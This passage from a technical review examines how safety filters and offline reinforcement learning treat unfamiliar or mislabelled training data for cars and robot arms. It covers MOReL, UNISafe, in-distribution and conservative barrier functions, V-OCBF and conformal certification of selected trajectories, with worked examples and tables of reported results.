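Selecting samples by influence does not depend on this implementation. Suppose a model predicts stopping distance as cv², with c at 0.09 instead of the true 0.1. Engineers have one trusted test, a stop from 10 m/s in 10 metres. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient of the test loss with respect to c is −100. The table uses the corrected sign, so a positive product means that training on the sample reduces the test error. It assumes the acceptance rule treats only speeds up to 5 m/s as familiar.

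| Training sample | Gradient | Product with test gradient | Acceptance rule | Selection by influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, wrongly recorded as 1.5 metres | 19 | −1,875 | Keeps | Removes |
| 15 m/s, correctly recorded as 22.5 metres | −506 | 50,625 | Rejects | Keeps |
| 15 m/s, wrongly labelled by a network as 12.5 metres | 1,744 | −174,375 | Rejects | Removes |

The criteria give different results for familiar samples with wrong labels and unfamiliar samples with correct ones. Selecting by influence works better in both cases here, but it requires test outcomes that engineers can trust. It works here partly because the model has the right formula, so a test at 10 m/s is informative about a sample at 15 m/s. With a flexible network, tests at low speeds might provide little information about labels at high speeds. An unfamiliarity score requires no test outcomes, and DA-CBF keeps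 the original filter's disagreement test at run time.

### Percentiles without error bounds

None of these methods has a threshold with a bounded error rate. M2AC and DA-CBF remove a fixed share of samples, regardless of how many are bad. WOMBET's users choose its limits, and MOPO has no threshold. MACURA, Infoprop and NEUBAY use percentiles, which resemble conformal thresholds but don't meet the conditions that the conformal guarantee requires.

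Infoprop and NEUBAY compute their percentiles on the dynamics model's own training data, so a limit at the 99th percentile may reject more than 1% of new transitions that resemble that data. MACURA's first steps also start from recorded training states, though the current policy chooses the actions.

The percentiles also apply to single steps or single variables. If a rule rejected 1% of familiar steps independently, it would end 63% of familiar rollouts within 100 steps. Infoprop also sets a separate limit for each variable, so with 11 state variables, as many as 11% of the recorded transitions could exceed at least one of the single-step limits.

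Engineers could bound the rate of false rejections by holding out complete recorded trajectories, replaying their actions in the model and calibrating on the results, as OA-CBF does. They could also measure false acceptances by comparing each accepted prediction with the state that followed in the recording. If 38 of 1,900 accepted predictions were off by more than a chosen tolerance, the measured rate would be 2%.

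Both figures would apply to the recorded driver's behaviour. A policy in training chooses different actions and favours those with high predicted reward, including some where the prediction is too high. Its rollouts are therefore not exchangeable with the recordings, and the share of bad transitions that pass the threshold could be much higher than 2%.

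## Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe during training

In the swerving example, dropping an unreliable sample left the policy's overestimate in place. Training can instead keep the sample but give it the value of a failure, so that the policy learns to avoid the unfamiliar state. Engineers then don't need to know what would happen in that state, but the controller will also avoid unfamiliar states that are harmless.

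### An absorbing state for the unknown

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to train policies from recorded data. Four networks predict the next state, and a state-action pair counts as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where it receives a penalty of κ at every step.

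Suppose a car moves along a row of five states. In states 1 and 2 it can stop, which is worth 0, or drive on to the next state. In states 3 and 4 it is going too fast to stop. State 5 is unfamiliar, and the network wrongly predicts that it leads to a goal worth 10. There are no other rewards, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The top row of the table gives the values a policy would learn from that prediction. MOReL replaces the goal with HALT, which has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 if κ is 1. Each later row gives the values after updating every state once from the row above.

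| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the network's prediction | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| After one update | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | −9.0 |
| After two | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.3 | −8.1 | −9.0 |
| After three | 5.9 | 6.6 | −7.3 | −8.1 | −9.0 |
| After four | 5.9 | 0 | −7.3 | −8.1 | −9.0 |
| After five | 0 | 0 | −7.3 | −8.1 | −9.0 |

States 3 and 4 are familiar, but they get low values because the car cannot avoid state 5 from there. The low value stops spreading at state 2, the last place where the car can stop. If engineers had dropped the samples from state 5 instead, nothing would have corrected its value of 9, and the top row would not have changed.

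MOReL adds up rewards, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. If driving on from state 2 earned a reward of 7, the total value of driving on would be about 0.4, and the policy would drive into the unfamiliar state.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that this pessimistic model can overestimate a policy's value by only a limited amount, which shrinks as the model becomes more accurate on the pairs it treats as known. The model may underestimate a good policy's value by much more. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. Under the bound, HALT lowers a policy's value by at most about 73 if the policy first meets an unknown pair after 100 steps, and by at most about 1.3 if it does so after 500 steps.

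The threshold is the mean disagreement on the training data plus β standard deviations. This rule does not bound the error rate, and Kidambi and colleagues tuned their settings by running policies in the test environment, which engineers could not safely do with a car. On simulated walking and running robots, MOReL had the highest reward in 12 of 20 comparisons. Planning in the same kind of model without HALT also worked well at first, but performance could fall sharply after a few hundred policy updates.

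### False escapes in a world model

UNISafe, by Seo and colleagues, treats unfamiliar states as unsafe when training a safety filter. The filter is trained on trajectories that a world model generates from recorded starting states. The world model compresses camera images into a vector z, predicts the next z after each action, and estimates a failure margin ℓ(z), which is negative when the model classifies z as a failure.

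In one example, a simulated car must avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the world model's training data contain no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When a generated trajectory takes the car into the rectangle, the model predicts that the car jumps to open ground. A safety filter trained on this trajectory would learn that driving into the rectangle is safe.

The predicted state after the jump looks ordinary, because generative models tend to produce outputs that resemble their training data even when their inputs do not. A score based only on the predicted state could therefore miss the error. UNISafe scores the transition, which consists of the state and the action taken in it.

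A separate ensemble of small networks learns to predict the next z, and the Jensen-Rényi divergence between their predictions gives the uncertainty u. Training several complete world models would take a lot of compute, and the vectors they had to predict would keep changing during training. But the small networks might agree where the world model is wrong.

### Adding uncertainty to the failure margin

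UNISafe attaches u to the state and combines two margins:

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}.

Here ε is the calibrated threshold and κ is a positive scale factor. The combined margin is negative if the world model recognises a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds ε. The value function then follows the update

V(z, u) = (1 − γ)ℓ̃(z, u) + γ min{ℓ̃(z, u), max over actions of V(z′, u′)}.

When γ is close to 1, this is the safety value function from the braking example, except that unfamiliar transitions also count as failures. The table shows the car's path through the false escape, assuming that ε is 0.5, κ is 2 and no other action is available. Each uncertainty value is for the transition that led to the state.

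| Generated state | Failure margin ℓ | Uncertainty u | Combined margin | Value without u | Value with u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the rectangle | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 |
| At its edge | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| On open ground after the jump | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Driving on | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Because the update takes a minimum, neither the safe-looking state at the end nor a large reward can offset the uncertain jump. In MOReL, a large reward can offset it.

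The discount factor affects how many steps before an unfamiliar state the value becomes negative. Suppose familiar states have a margin of 1, the unfamiliar state has a margin of −1, and the car cannot turn away. The value k steps before the unfamiliar state is then 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.85, this is negative for only the last four steps, so the filter would treat earlier states as safe even though the car cannot avoid the unfamiliar one. With γ = 0.9999, it is negative for about 6,900 steps. For the robot arm experiments, Seo and colleagues raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training.

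In use, the filter replaces a proposed action if the uncertainty about its result exceeds ε or the value of the next state is too low. The replacement comes from a fallback policy trained to choose the highest-value action.

### Two tests with a simulated car

Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a problem whose correct answer they could compute on a grid. A car moved at 1 m/s and could steer left, steer right or go straight. Leaving a central band counted as a failure, and all 1,000 training trajectories stayed inside the band, so the data contained no failures.

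Seo and colleagues compared five scores, each with a threshold calibrated on the same held-out data. The table shows the share of safe and unsafe states that each resulting filter classified correctly, and the share of runs from safe starting points in which its fallback policy kept the car safe. For the last two rows, they shifted the calibrated threshold and did not report run results.

| Score | Safe states correct | Unsafe states correct | Balanced accuracy | Safe runs |
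|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 97% |
| Variance of the networks' means | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 94% |
| Largest variance any network predicts | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79% |
| Flow density of state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 77% |
| Flow density of state alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 64% |
| Divergence, threshold raised by 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.71 | Not given |
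| Divergence, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 | Not given |

The density of the state alone missed 44% of unsafe states, as expected from the false-escape argument. Including the action reduced this to 13%. The divergence performed only slightly better than the variance of the means, which Seo and colleagues attribute to the low noise in this task.

Raising the threshold did much more harm than lowering it by the same amount. The higher threshold let through most of the false escapes, while the lower one mainly made the filter more cautious. This test favours the method, though, because the edge of the training data was also the edge of the safe region.

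In the second test, the car had to avoid a circle in the middle of the area. The data consisted of 1,000 expert trajectories, which never entered a state from which a crash was inevitable, and 50 random ones. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, the same kind of filter without the uncertainty term. LatentSafe classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting points, with the car heading for the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of runs and LatentSafe in 63%. Across about 10,000 starting points, most of them easier, LatentSafe did slightly better, with 98% of runs safe compared with 97% for UNISafe.

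In this task, a car that avoided the circle could drive out of the area that the recordings covered and into states that were safe but unfamiliar. To prevent excessive caution, Seo and colleagues tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the recorded area. They could do this because they already knew the region outside was safe. On a new robot, engineers may not know which unfamiliar regions are harmless.

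### Pulling blocks from a stack

In the block task, a simulated robot arm with two cameras had to pull out the middle block of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, including failures, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

They also tested three other cautious filters. One learned only from successful runs. The other two used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions absent from the data without estimating uncertainty. CQL applies this penalty to recorded transitions, and COMBO also applies it to transitions generated by the world model. A run is unfinished if it reaches the time limit without success or failure.

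| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2.3% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 54.8% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe, variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| UNISafe, largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 38.7% |
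| UNISafe, flow density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 27.9% |
| UNISafe, Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

Every version of UNISafe had fewer failures than LatentSafe. Seo and colleagues write that their standard version, which uses the divergence, had the lowest failure rate, but the rate with the variance of the means was two percentage points lower. That gap could easily be due to chance. However, 28% of runs were unfinished with the variance of the means and 8% with the divergence, a difference that chance could not easily explain. Among the runs that ended in success or failure, the arm failed in 25% with the variance of the means and 22% with the divergence. The variance of the means, the cruder score, therefore seems to have avoided some failures by preventing the arm from finishing.

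The standard version of UNISafe can also stall when paired with a different underlying controller. With a policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, it reduced failures from 44% to 15% but raised unfinished runs from 4% to 28%, so success rose only from 52% to 57%.

Seo and colleagues also tested a policy trained with a soft penalty on uncertainty, similar to MOPO's. It failed in 63% of runs on its own and in 26% with UNISafe as a filter, although a third of the filtered runs were unfinished. On blocks with varied sizes, weights and friction, the filter reduced failures from 95% to 36%. They tried only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

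In the hardware trial, a robot arm played Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. The training data contained 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 trajectories without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had toppled the tower, this time with a filter that could override them. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions and LatentSafe 8%.

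That is a large difference, but a filter that held the arm still would also have kept the tower standing. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could tilt and extract blocks with UNISafe running, but Seo and colleagues did not measure how often the person succeeded. The trial also used only one arrangement of blocks.

### Unsafe examples from unlikely actions

MOReL and UNISafe measure disagreement about what will happen next. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, instead create unsafe examples from actions that the demonstrators were unlikely to take. Their method needs only safe demonstrations:

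1. Train a network to imitate the demonstrators. For each state, it gives a probability density over actions.
2. At each recorded state, sample random actions and select those with a density below a threshold.
3. Use a learned dynamics model to predict the state one step after each selected action, and label that state unsafe.
4. Train a barrier to be positive on recorded states and negative on the generated ones, and to satisfy the barrier inequality for the recorded actions.

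Predicting only one step keeps the generated states close to the data, where they help locate the boundary. Engineers set the density threshold by hand.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations with camera images. In one, a robot crossed a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the other, a car drove through a corridor with four right-angled turns, while its controller always told it to go straight. They compared the barrier with two filters that check only the next action, one using the imitation network's density and the other using ensemble disagreement. The table gives the share of time in collision (or, for the robot, outside the room) and the total size of the filter's corrections. For each of the two simpler filters, it shows results for whichever of three thresholds led to the fewest collisions.

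| Filter | Robot: time in collision | Robot: corrections | Car: time in collision | Car: corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |
| Imitation density | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |

The barrier led to fewer collisions than the density filter and made smaller corrections overall. Its advantage may come from taking later states into account, so it can begin a gentle turn before a sharp one becomes necessary. However, the simpler filters sampled 200 actions at each step and, if none passed, let the original action through. A safer fallback might have improved their results. Castañeda and colleagues note that their training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points, so it does not guarantee that the system stays in-distribution.

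An action that nobody took in one state can lead to a state that somebody visited in another drive. Suppose one driver always holds a steady 10 m/s at 30 metres from a wall. Full braking there has a low density, so the method predicts the resulting state (9 m/s at 28.1 metres after 0.2 seconds) and labels it unsafe. If another driver passed 28 metres at 9 m/s, nearly the same state also has a safe label. The barrier must fit both labels, and the unsafe label trains the filter to treat braking as dangerous.

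Tabbara and Sibai report this kind of mislabelling. They trained several filters on recordings of a robot avoiding a round obstacle and tested each with three controllers. The filters received the robot's position in one version of the task and camera images in the other. The table shows averages over the three controllers. A run can include a collision and still reach the goal.

| Filter | Position: reached goal | Position: collided | Camera: reached goal | Camera: collided |
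|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned barrier | 93.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 14.0% |
| In-distribution barrier | 5.8% | 34.5% | 96.0% | 34.7% |
| Conservative barrier | 93.1% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.3% |

Tabbara and Sibai explain that the recorded paths lay close together in the position version, so the generated unsafe states overlapped with safe ones. The paths were further apart in the camera version.

The demonstrators' behavior may also explain why the same method did so well in the original tests. In the room simulation, Castañeda and colleagues moved the robot at random and kept only the runs without collisions, so the actions missing from their data were mostly ones that led to collisions. Tabbara and Sibai, by contrast, recorded a controller heading for a goal, so their data would lack many harmless actions that did not help it reach the goal.

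On two simulated robots that had to stay below a speed limit, labelling every sampled neighbour unsafe, however likely the action, was worse on average than using no filter. For the swimming robot, the average cost, which counts time above the limit, rose from 1.49 to at least 6.6. The extra labels made the robot less safe, probably because contradictory labels on nearby states distorted the barrier.

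### Lowering values without assigning labels

Tabbara and Sibai's own method, the conservative barrier function, also samples random actions and predicts the resulting states, but it does not label them. It adds a term to the training loss that pushes their barrier values down:

w · average over safe states of T ln Σᵥ exp(B(x′ᵥ)/T),

where x′ᵥ is the predicted state after sampled action v, w sets the strength of the push, and T sets how strongly it concentrates on the highest values. For example, if two sampled states have barrier values of 3 and 1 and T is 0.7, the higher one receives about 95% of the push.

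The term lowers the barrier's value on familiar and unfamiliar states alike. On familiar safe states, the rest of the loss raises the value again. Unfamiliar states have no labels to counteract the term, so their values should settle lower. The barrier can still be positive there, whereas an explicit unsafe label would force it to be negative.

In the position version of the robot task, this extra term made no real difference because the ordinary barrier already avoided every collision. It helped with camera images and on the speed-limited robots. For the swimming robot, the average cost fell from 1.49 without a filter to 0.59 with the extra term, while the reward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30. The ordinary barrier raised the cost to 2.34. But Tabbara and Sibai picked the best settings and training checkpoints for each filter on these robots. Also, w and T have no calibrated error rate.

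### Learning only from recorded actions

The method in *V-OCBF* avoids the need to judge unfamiliar actions during training. Its target for the barrier at state x uses only the recorded next state x′:

target = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), B(x′)}.

The true safety value is based on the best available action, but the recorded driver may have chosen a worse one. V-OCBF compensates by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. If y is the target minus B(x), the loss is τy² when y is positive and (1 − τ)y² when it is negative, with τ above 0.5.

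For the braking car at 12 metres and 10 m/s, full braking leads to a state with a barrier value of 2, while holding the speed for 0.2 seconds leads to one with a value of 0. The true value is 2. If half the recorded drivers braked and half did not, ordinary averaging gives 1, but with τ = 0.9 the learned value is 1.8. The learned value falls to 1 if only one driver in ten braked, and to 0 if none did. The method can therefore learn from good actions in the data, but it undervalues rare ones and cannot discover missing ones.

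The table shows results for a simulated vehicle avoiding an obstacle. Every filter used the same controller, which imitated the recorded behaviour.

| Filter | Safe runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 92.5% | 44.6 |
| In-distribution barrier | 92.9% | 48.2 |
| Conservative barrier | 93.6% | 49.7 |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 |

Safe runs fell to 94.6% and the reward to 46.4 when a similar barrier was trained through a learned dynamics model. This supports the decision to avoid using predicted outcomes of unrecorded actions during training.

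The running filter lacks this protection. V-OCBF uses a learned dynamics model to choose corrections at run time, and these may be actions that don't appear in the recorded data. Its loss also doesn't lower the barrier in unfamiliar states, where the network still extrapolates. A filter trained this way on drives below 5 m/s could make the same mistake at 15 m/s as the network in the original example.

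### When marking helps and when it prevents action

Marking unfamiliar states as unsafe is most useful when the learner searches for high values, as a policy or a fallback controller does, because the search is likely to find any state whose value is overestimated.

The benefit also depends on how many real failures the data contain. In the car task with the circular obstacle, Seo and colleagues kept the 1,000 expert trajectories and varied the number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. The table shows balanced accuracy.

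| Random trajectories | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no recorded failures, LatentSafe did no better than chance. With 500 random trajectories, the world model and failure classifier were accurate enough that the uncertainty term gave no further benefit. If engineers can collect failures safely, as with a toy car or a soft obstacle, more data can replace the assumption that unfamiliar states are unsafe.

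Otherwise, the choice depends on how many unfamiliar states are really unsafe. If engineers must give them all the same label and a wrong "safe" is much worse than a wrong "unsafe", the earlier rule for weighing errors favours "unsafe" even when few of the states are unsafe. If the two errors are equally bad, it favours "unsafe" only when most of the states are unsafe. If engineers leave the states out of training, the network extrapolates a label for each one, which could be better than a shared label if it extrapolates well.

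This rule adds up the harm from each label separately, but in control a single wrong label can make many other states unusable. Suppose the car in the five-state row could not stop anywhere. The low value would spread back to state 1, and a filter would reject every action in all five states. An aircraft that must keep moving to stay in the air could face this problem if all its routes led through unfamiliar conditions. Even a robot that can stop may be unable to do its job. If no recording passes through a doorway, marking it unsafe makes every goal beyond it unreachable.

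If the braking car's recordings cover only speeds below 5 m/s, marking higher speeds as unsafe keeps the car slow and prevents the error at 15 m/s. But if the filter is switched on when the car is already travelling at 15 m/s, the car starts in a state that the filter treats as a failure. With MOReL's HALT, every action there would have the same future value, so the policy would not learn to prefer braking. UNISafe's margin falls gradually as uncertainty rises, which could favour braking towards familiar speeds, but only if uncertainty falls steadily as the car slows.

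Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. When that assumption fails, they propose that the robot halt and ask for help if the result of the fallback action is itself too uncertain. In the Jenga demonstration, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. A robot arm can usually wait for a person, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause the collision its filter was meant to prevent.

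## Guarantees on the selected training set

A calibrated threshold limits the chance of an error on a single query, such as rejecting a familiar drive. But a safety filter learns from all the samples that pass, so engineers also need to limit the share of bad samples among them, which a low error rate per query does not ensure.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows the problem with data on potential HIV drugs, of which only 3% were active. Conformal prediction gave each molecule a set of possible labels with a 90% chance of including the correct one. Among the molecules whose set contained only "active", about 80% were inactive. When the chance was raised to 99%, more than 35% were still inactive. The 90% and 99% chances are averages over all molecules, and most molecules received the set "active or inactive", which is always correct.

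The same thing can happen with driving data, because the share of unsafe states in the accepted set depends partly on how common they are in the pool. Engineers cannot calculate this share from the scores alone. Two cars could record the same speeds and distances and so get the same scores, but if one has worn brakes, more of its states are unsafe. Engineers therefore need true labels for some of the samples, ideally ones drawn at random from the pool.

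### Ranking trajectories by safety

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select recorded trajectories for a policy to imitate. A trajectory counts as unsafe if its total cost, such as the time a robot spends in hazardous areas, exceeds a budget. Their method uses two simpler judgments instead of a cost for every step: which of two short clips is safer, and whether a whole trajectory went over budget.

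The comparisons train the score. A network V gives each state a number, and the modelled probability that clip A is safer than clip B is

logistic(sum of V over A − sum of V over B).

If the sums are 5 and 3, the probability is 88%. Haroon and Fleming train V on 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips. A trajectory's score is the average of V over its states, and a higher score means a safer trajectory.

This score ranks samples by how safe they are, regardless of how familiar they are. If most recorded drivers race towards the wall, racing should still get a low score, and a single unusually cautious drive can get a high one.

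The yes-or-no labels then determine how much of the ranking to keep:

1. Before drawing any labels, list 12 candidate selections, from the top 15% of trajectories to the top 70%.
2. Draw 200 trajectories at random from the whole pool and label each one as within or over budget.
3. Test whether the labels are strong enough evidence that at most 25% of the top 15% are unsafe.
4. If so, test the next larger selection, and continue until a test fails. Keep the largest selection that passed.
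5. If the top 15% fails, issue no certificate. The method then returns a fallback selection, marked as uncertified, whose size is a cautious estimate of the share of safe trajectories in the pool.

### Testing with 30 labels

Only about 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15%. If k of them are unsafe, the test calculates the probability of finding k or fewer unsafe trajectories if the selection only just broke the 25% limit. The selection passes if that probability, the p-value, is at most 10%.

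The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement from a finite pool. For a large selection, the binomial distribution is a good approximation:

P(k or fewer) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(30, i) · 0.25ⁱ · 0.75³⁰⁻ⁱ.

This gives 3.7% for three unsafe trajectories, 9.8% for four and 20.3% for five. To certify a limit of 25%, therefore, at most four of the 30 labelled trajectories (about 13%) can be unsafe.

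The next table shows how often a selection would pass, depending on how much of it is really unsafe.

| True unsafe share | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 98% | 82% | 52% | 26% | 10% | 3% |

A selection that is 20% unsafe meets the limit but usually fails the test, because 30 labels are too few to distinguish it from one that breaks the limit.

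Because the tests run in a fixed order, the chance of returning a bad selection, meaning one that is more than 25% unsafe, stays at or below 10% even with up to 12 tests. Suppose the fourth selection is the first bad one in the list. The method can return a bad selection only if it reaches and passes the fourth test, and the chance of passing that test is at most 10%. This holds even if the unsafe share rises and falls along the list.

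A standard correction for 12 tests would instead run each test at a level of 10%/12, or 0.8%. With 30 labels, each test would then allow only one unsafe trajectory. On one task, this correction cut the chance of a certificate from 65% to 30%.

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced this general approach, which treats each possible setting of a system as a hypothesis to test. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), such methods control the chosen error regardless of the model's quality or the distribution of the data. A poor safety score therefore makes certificates rarer, but the guarantee still holds.

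### How far to trust a certificate

The 10% limit applies to the chance that the method issues a certificate and the selection breaks the 25% limit. The share of issued certificates that are wrong can be higher than 10%. Haroon and Fleming measured the difference between these two rates by redrawing the 200 labels thousands of times for each task. In the table, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant are simulated robots with a speed limit. In the Goal tasks, a simple robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards.

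| Task | Chance of a certificate | Share of certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | Under 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 100% |

On PointGoal2 and Ant, even the best selection was more than 25% unsafe, so any certificate resulted from a lucky draw. An engineer who sees only one draw could not tell this from the certificate.

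Dividing 10% by the chance of a certificate gives an upper limit on the share of certificates that are wrong. For PointGoal1, this limit is about 15%. Engineers can estimate the chance of a certificate from the same 200 labels, because it depends only on the test of the top 15%. But the estimate tends to be too high where certificates are rare, which is also where certificates are least reliable.

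More labels help only if a good enough selection exists. On PointGoal1, 360 labels would raise the chance of obtaining a certificate to 90%. For Ant, no number of labels would make a 25% certificate both likely to be issued and correct.

### Results on fifteen tasks

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 simulated tasks: five with speed limits and ten in which a robot had to navigate around hazards. The method issued a certificate on four of the 15 tasks, and the policy's average cost was within budget on 12. The table compares the method with other ways of using the same recordings.

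| Training method | True safety labels used | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate every trajectory | None | 2 |
| Imitate a random selection | Only to set its size | 1 |
| Imitate the highest-reward trajectories | Only to set their number | 0 |
| Imitate every truly safe trajectory | One per trajectory | 12 |
| Imitate the calibrated selection | 200, plus clip comparisons | 12 |
| Imitate a selection made by a classifier | 200 | 11 |
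| Constrained decision transformer (CDT) | A cost for every step | 5 |

CDT learns to produce actions for a requested reward and cost. Even with the best requested cost for each task, it stayed within budget on only seven tasks.

Selecting safe trajectories clearly helped, but the certificate accounts for little of the improvement. Eight of the 12 successes came from uncertified fallback selections. A simpler version, which kept the estimated share of safe trajectories without running any test, also succeeded on 12 tasks. The classifier trained on the 200 labels did nearly as well, but it leaves no labels for checking the selection.

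The comparisons were also easier than real ones might be. Haroon and Fleming drew clips from trajectories with very high and very low costs and generated the comparisons from the simulator's true costs. A person would have to compare clips without knowing which trajectories had high or low costs. Adding errors to the simulated comparisons made the score worse, but wrong certificates stayed within the 10% limit.

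### Why selecting steps works less well

Another approach keeps every trajectory but gives more weight to the safer steps in each. Haroon and Fleming use a simple corridor to show how this can fail. At each step, a driver takes either a safe or a risky action, and a drive is safe only if every action is. Suppose 20% of drivers always act safely, and the others do so 70% of the time, independently at each step. Then 76% of the actions at each step are safe.

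A policy that imitates all the drivers sees only the current step, so it takes the safe action 76% of the time. Giving safe actions W times the weight of risky ones raises this to

0.76W / (0.76W + 0.24).

The policy must still choose correctly at every step, and its chance of doing so falls as the drive gets longer.

| Training method | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
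| Safe steps weighted 20 times | 85% | 21% | Below 0.01% |
| Safe steps weighted 400 times | 99% | 92% | 45% |
| Only wholly safe drives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Selecting whole drives works as soon as the data contain one that is safe throughout.

The experiments only partly support this explanation. Haroon and Fleming weighted steps by the simulator's true costs on nine tasks, and the policy stayed within budget on only two. On HalfCheetah, its average cost was 235 against a budget of 20. Weighting steps by the learned score kept the policy within budget on seven of the nine tasks, but some of those policies performed their tasks poorly. On HalfCheetah, the reward was only 544. Selecting whole trajectories earned about 2,100 on that task and stayed within budget on eight of the nine.

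Cutting trajectories into short clips also failed. A policy that imitated every truly safe clip was within budget on only two of the 15 tasks.

### Certified data and uncertified policies

The certificate covers only the training data. A policy can be unsafe even if all its training trajectories are safe, as in the three failures in the table's fourth row. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, 14.5% of the fallback selection was unsafe, well within the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. A larger selection from the same ranking reduced the cost to 15, so the first selection may have been too small to learn from.

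A selection can also fail the test even when most of its unsafe trajectories are only slightly over budget, because a trajectory with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 counts as fully unsafe.

How many unsafe training trajectories a policy can tolerate depends on how it learns. When Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on certified selections, all 36 runs stayed within the cost budget. On CarGoal1, CDT's average cost fell from 37 to 7, against a budget of 25. When they loosened the limit to 40% unsafe trajectories, CDT stayed within budget on only 14 of 24 selections, compared with 22 for plain imitation. CDT aims for high rewards, so it is more likely to copy the unsafe trajectories that earned them.

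Certifying a policy requires running it. Haroon and Fleming ran each policy for 2,000 new episodes and calculated an upper limit on its average cost. The limit was within budget on ten of the 15 tasks in every training run. Even when the average is within budget, single episodes can exceed it. Across all 15 tasks, the upper limit on the chance that an episode would exceed the budget was 22%, compared with 63% for policies trained to imitate every trajectory. In a car, these test runs could carry the risk that offline training was meant to avoid.

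### False discovery control

A related measure in statistics, the false discovery rate, is the expected share of mistakes among the items a procedure selects. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Given m items and a target rate q, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, then selects the k items with the smallest p-values.

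Which error the guarantee limits depends on the hypothesis that the p-values test. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each sample is familiar unless its score is strong evidence otherwise. The selected samples are therefore those flagged as unfamiliar, and the false discovery rate is the share of them that are actually familiar.

Like a conformal threshold, this protects familiar data but does not limit how much unfamiliar data remains. Suppose the procedure flags 100 samples from the earlier pool of 700 familiar and 300 unfamiliar ones, and 10 of them are familiar. It has met a 10% target, but 210 of the remaining 900 samples, or 23%, are unfamiliar.

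The samples' p-values also depend on one another, because they all use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets, but some other procedures lose their guarantees. For example, Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one alarm, can have a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when there are three test samples for every calibration sample.

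Jin and Candès reverse the hypothesis by assuming that each sample is bad unless strong evidence shows that it is good. The false discovery rate is then the share of bad samples in the selected set. Their method requires a calibration set with true labels.

With the scores they recommend for yes-or-no outcomes, the rule has a simple form. Suppose engineers have n labelled states and m unlabelled ones. At a given cutoff, R unlabelled states pass, along with b labelled states that are unsafe. The rule chooses the loosest cutoff for which

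m(b + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ qR.

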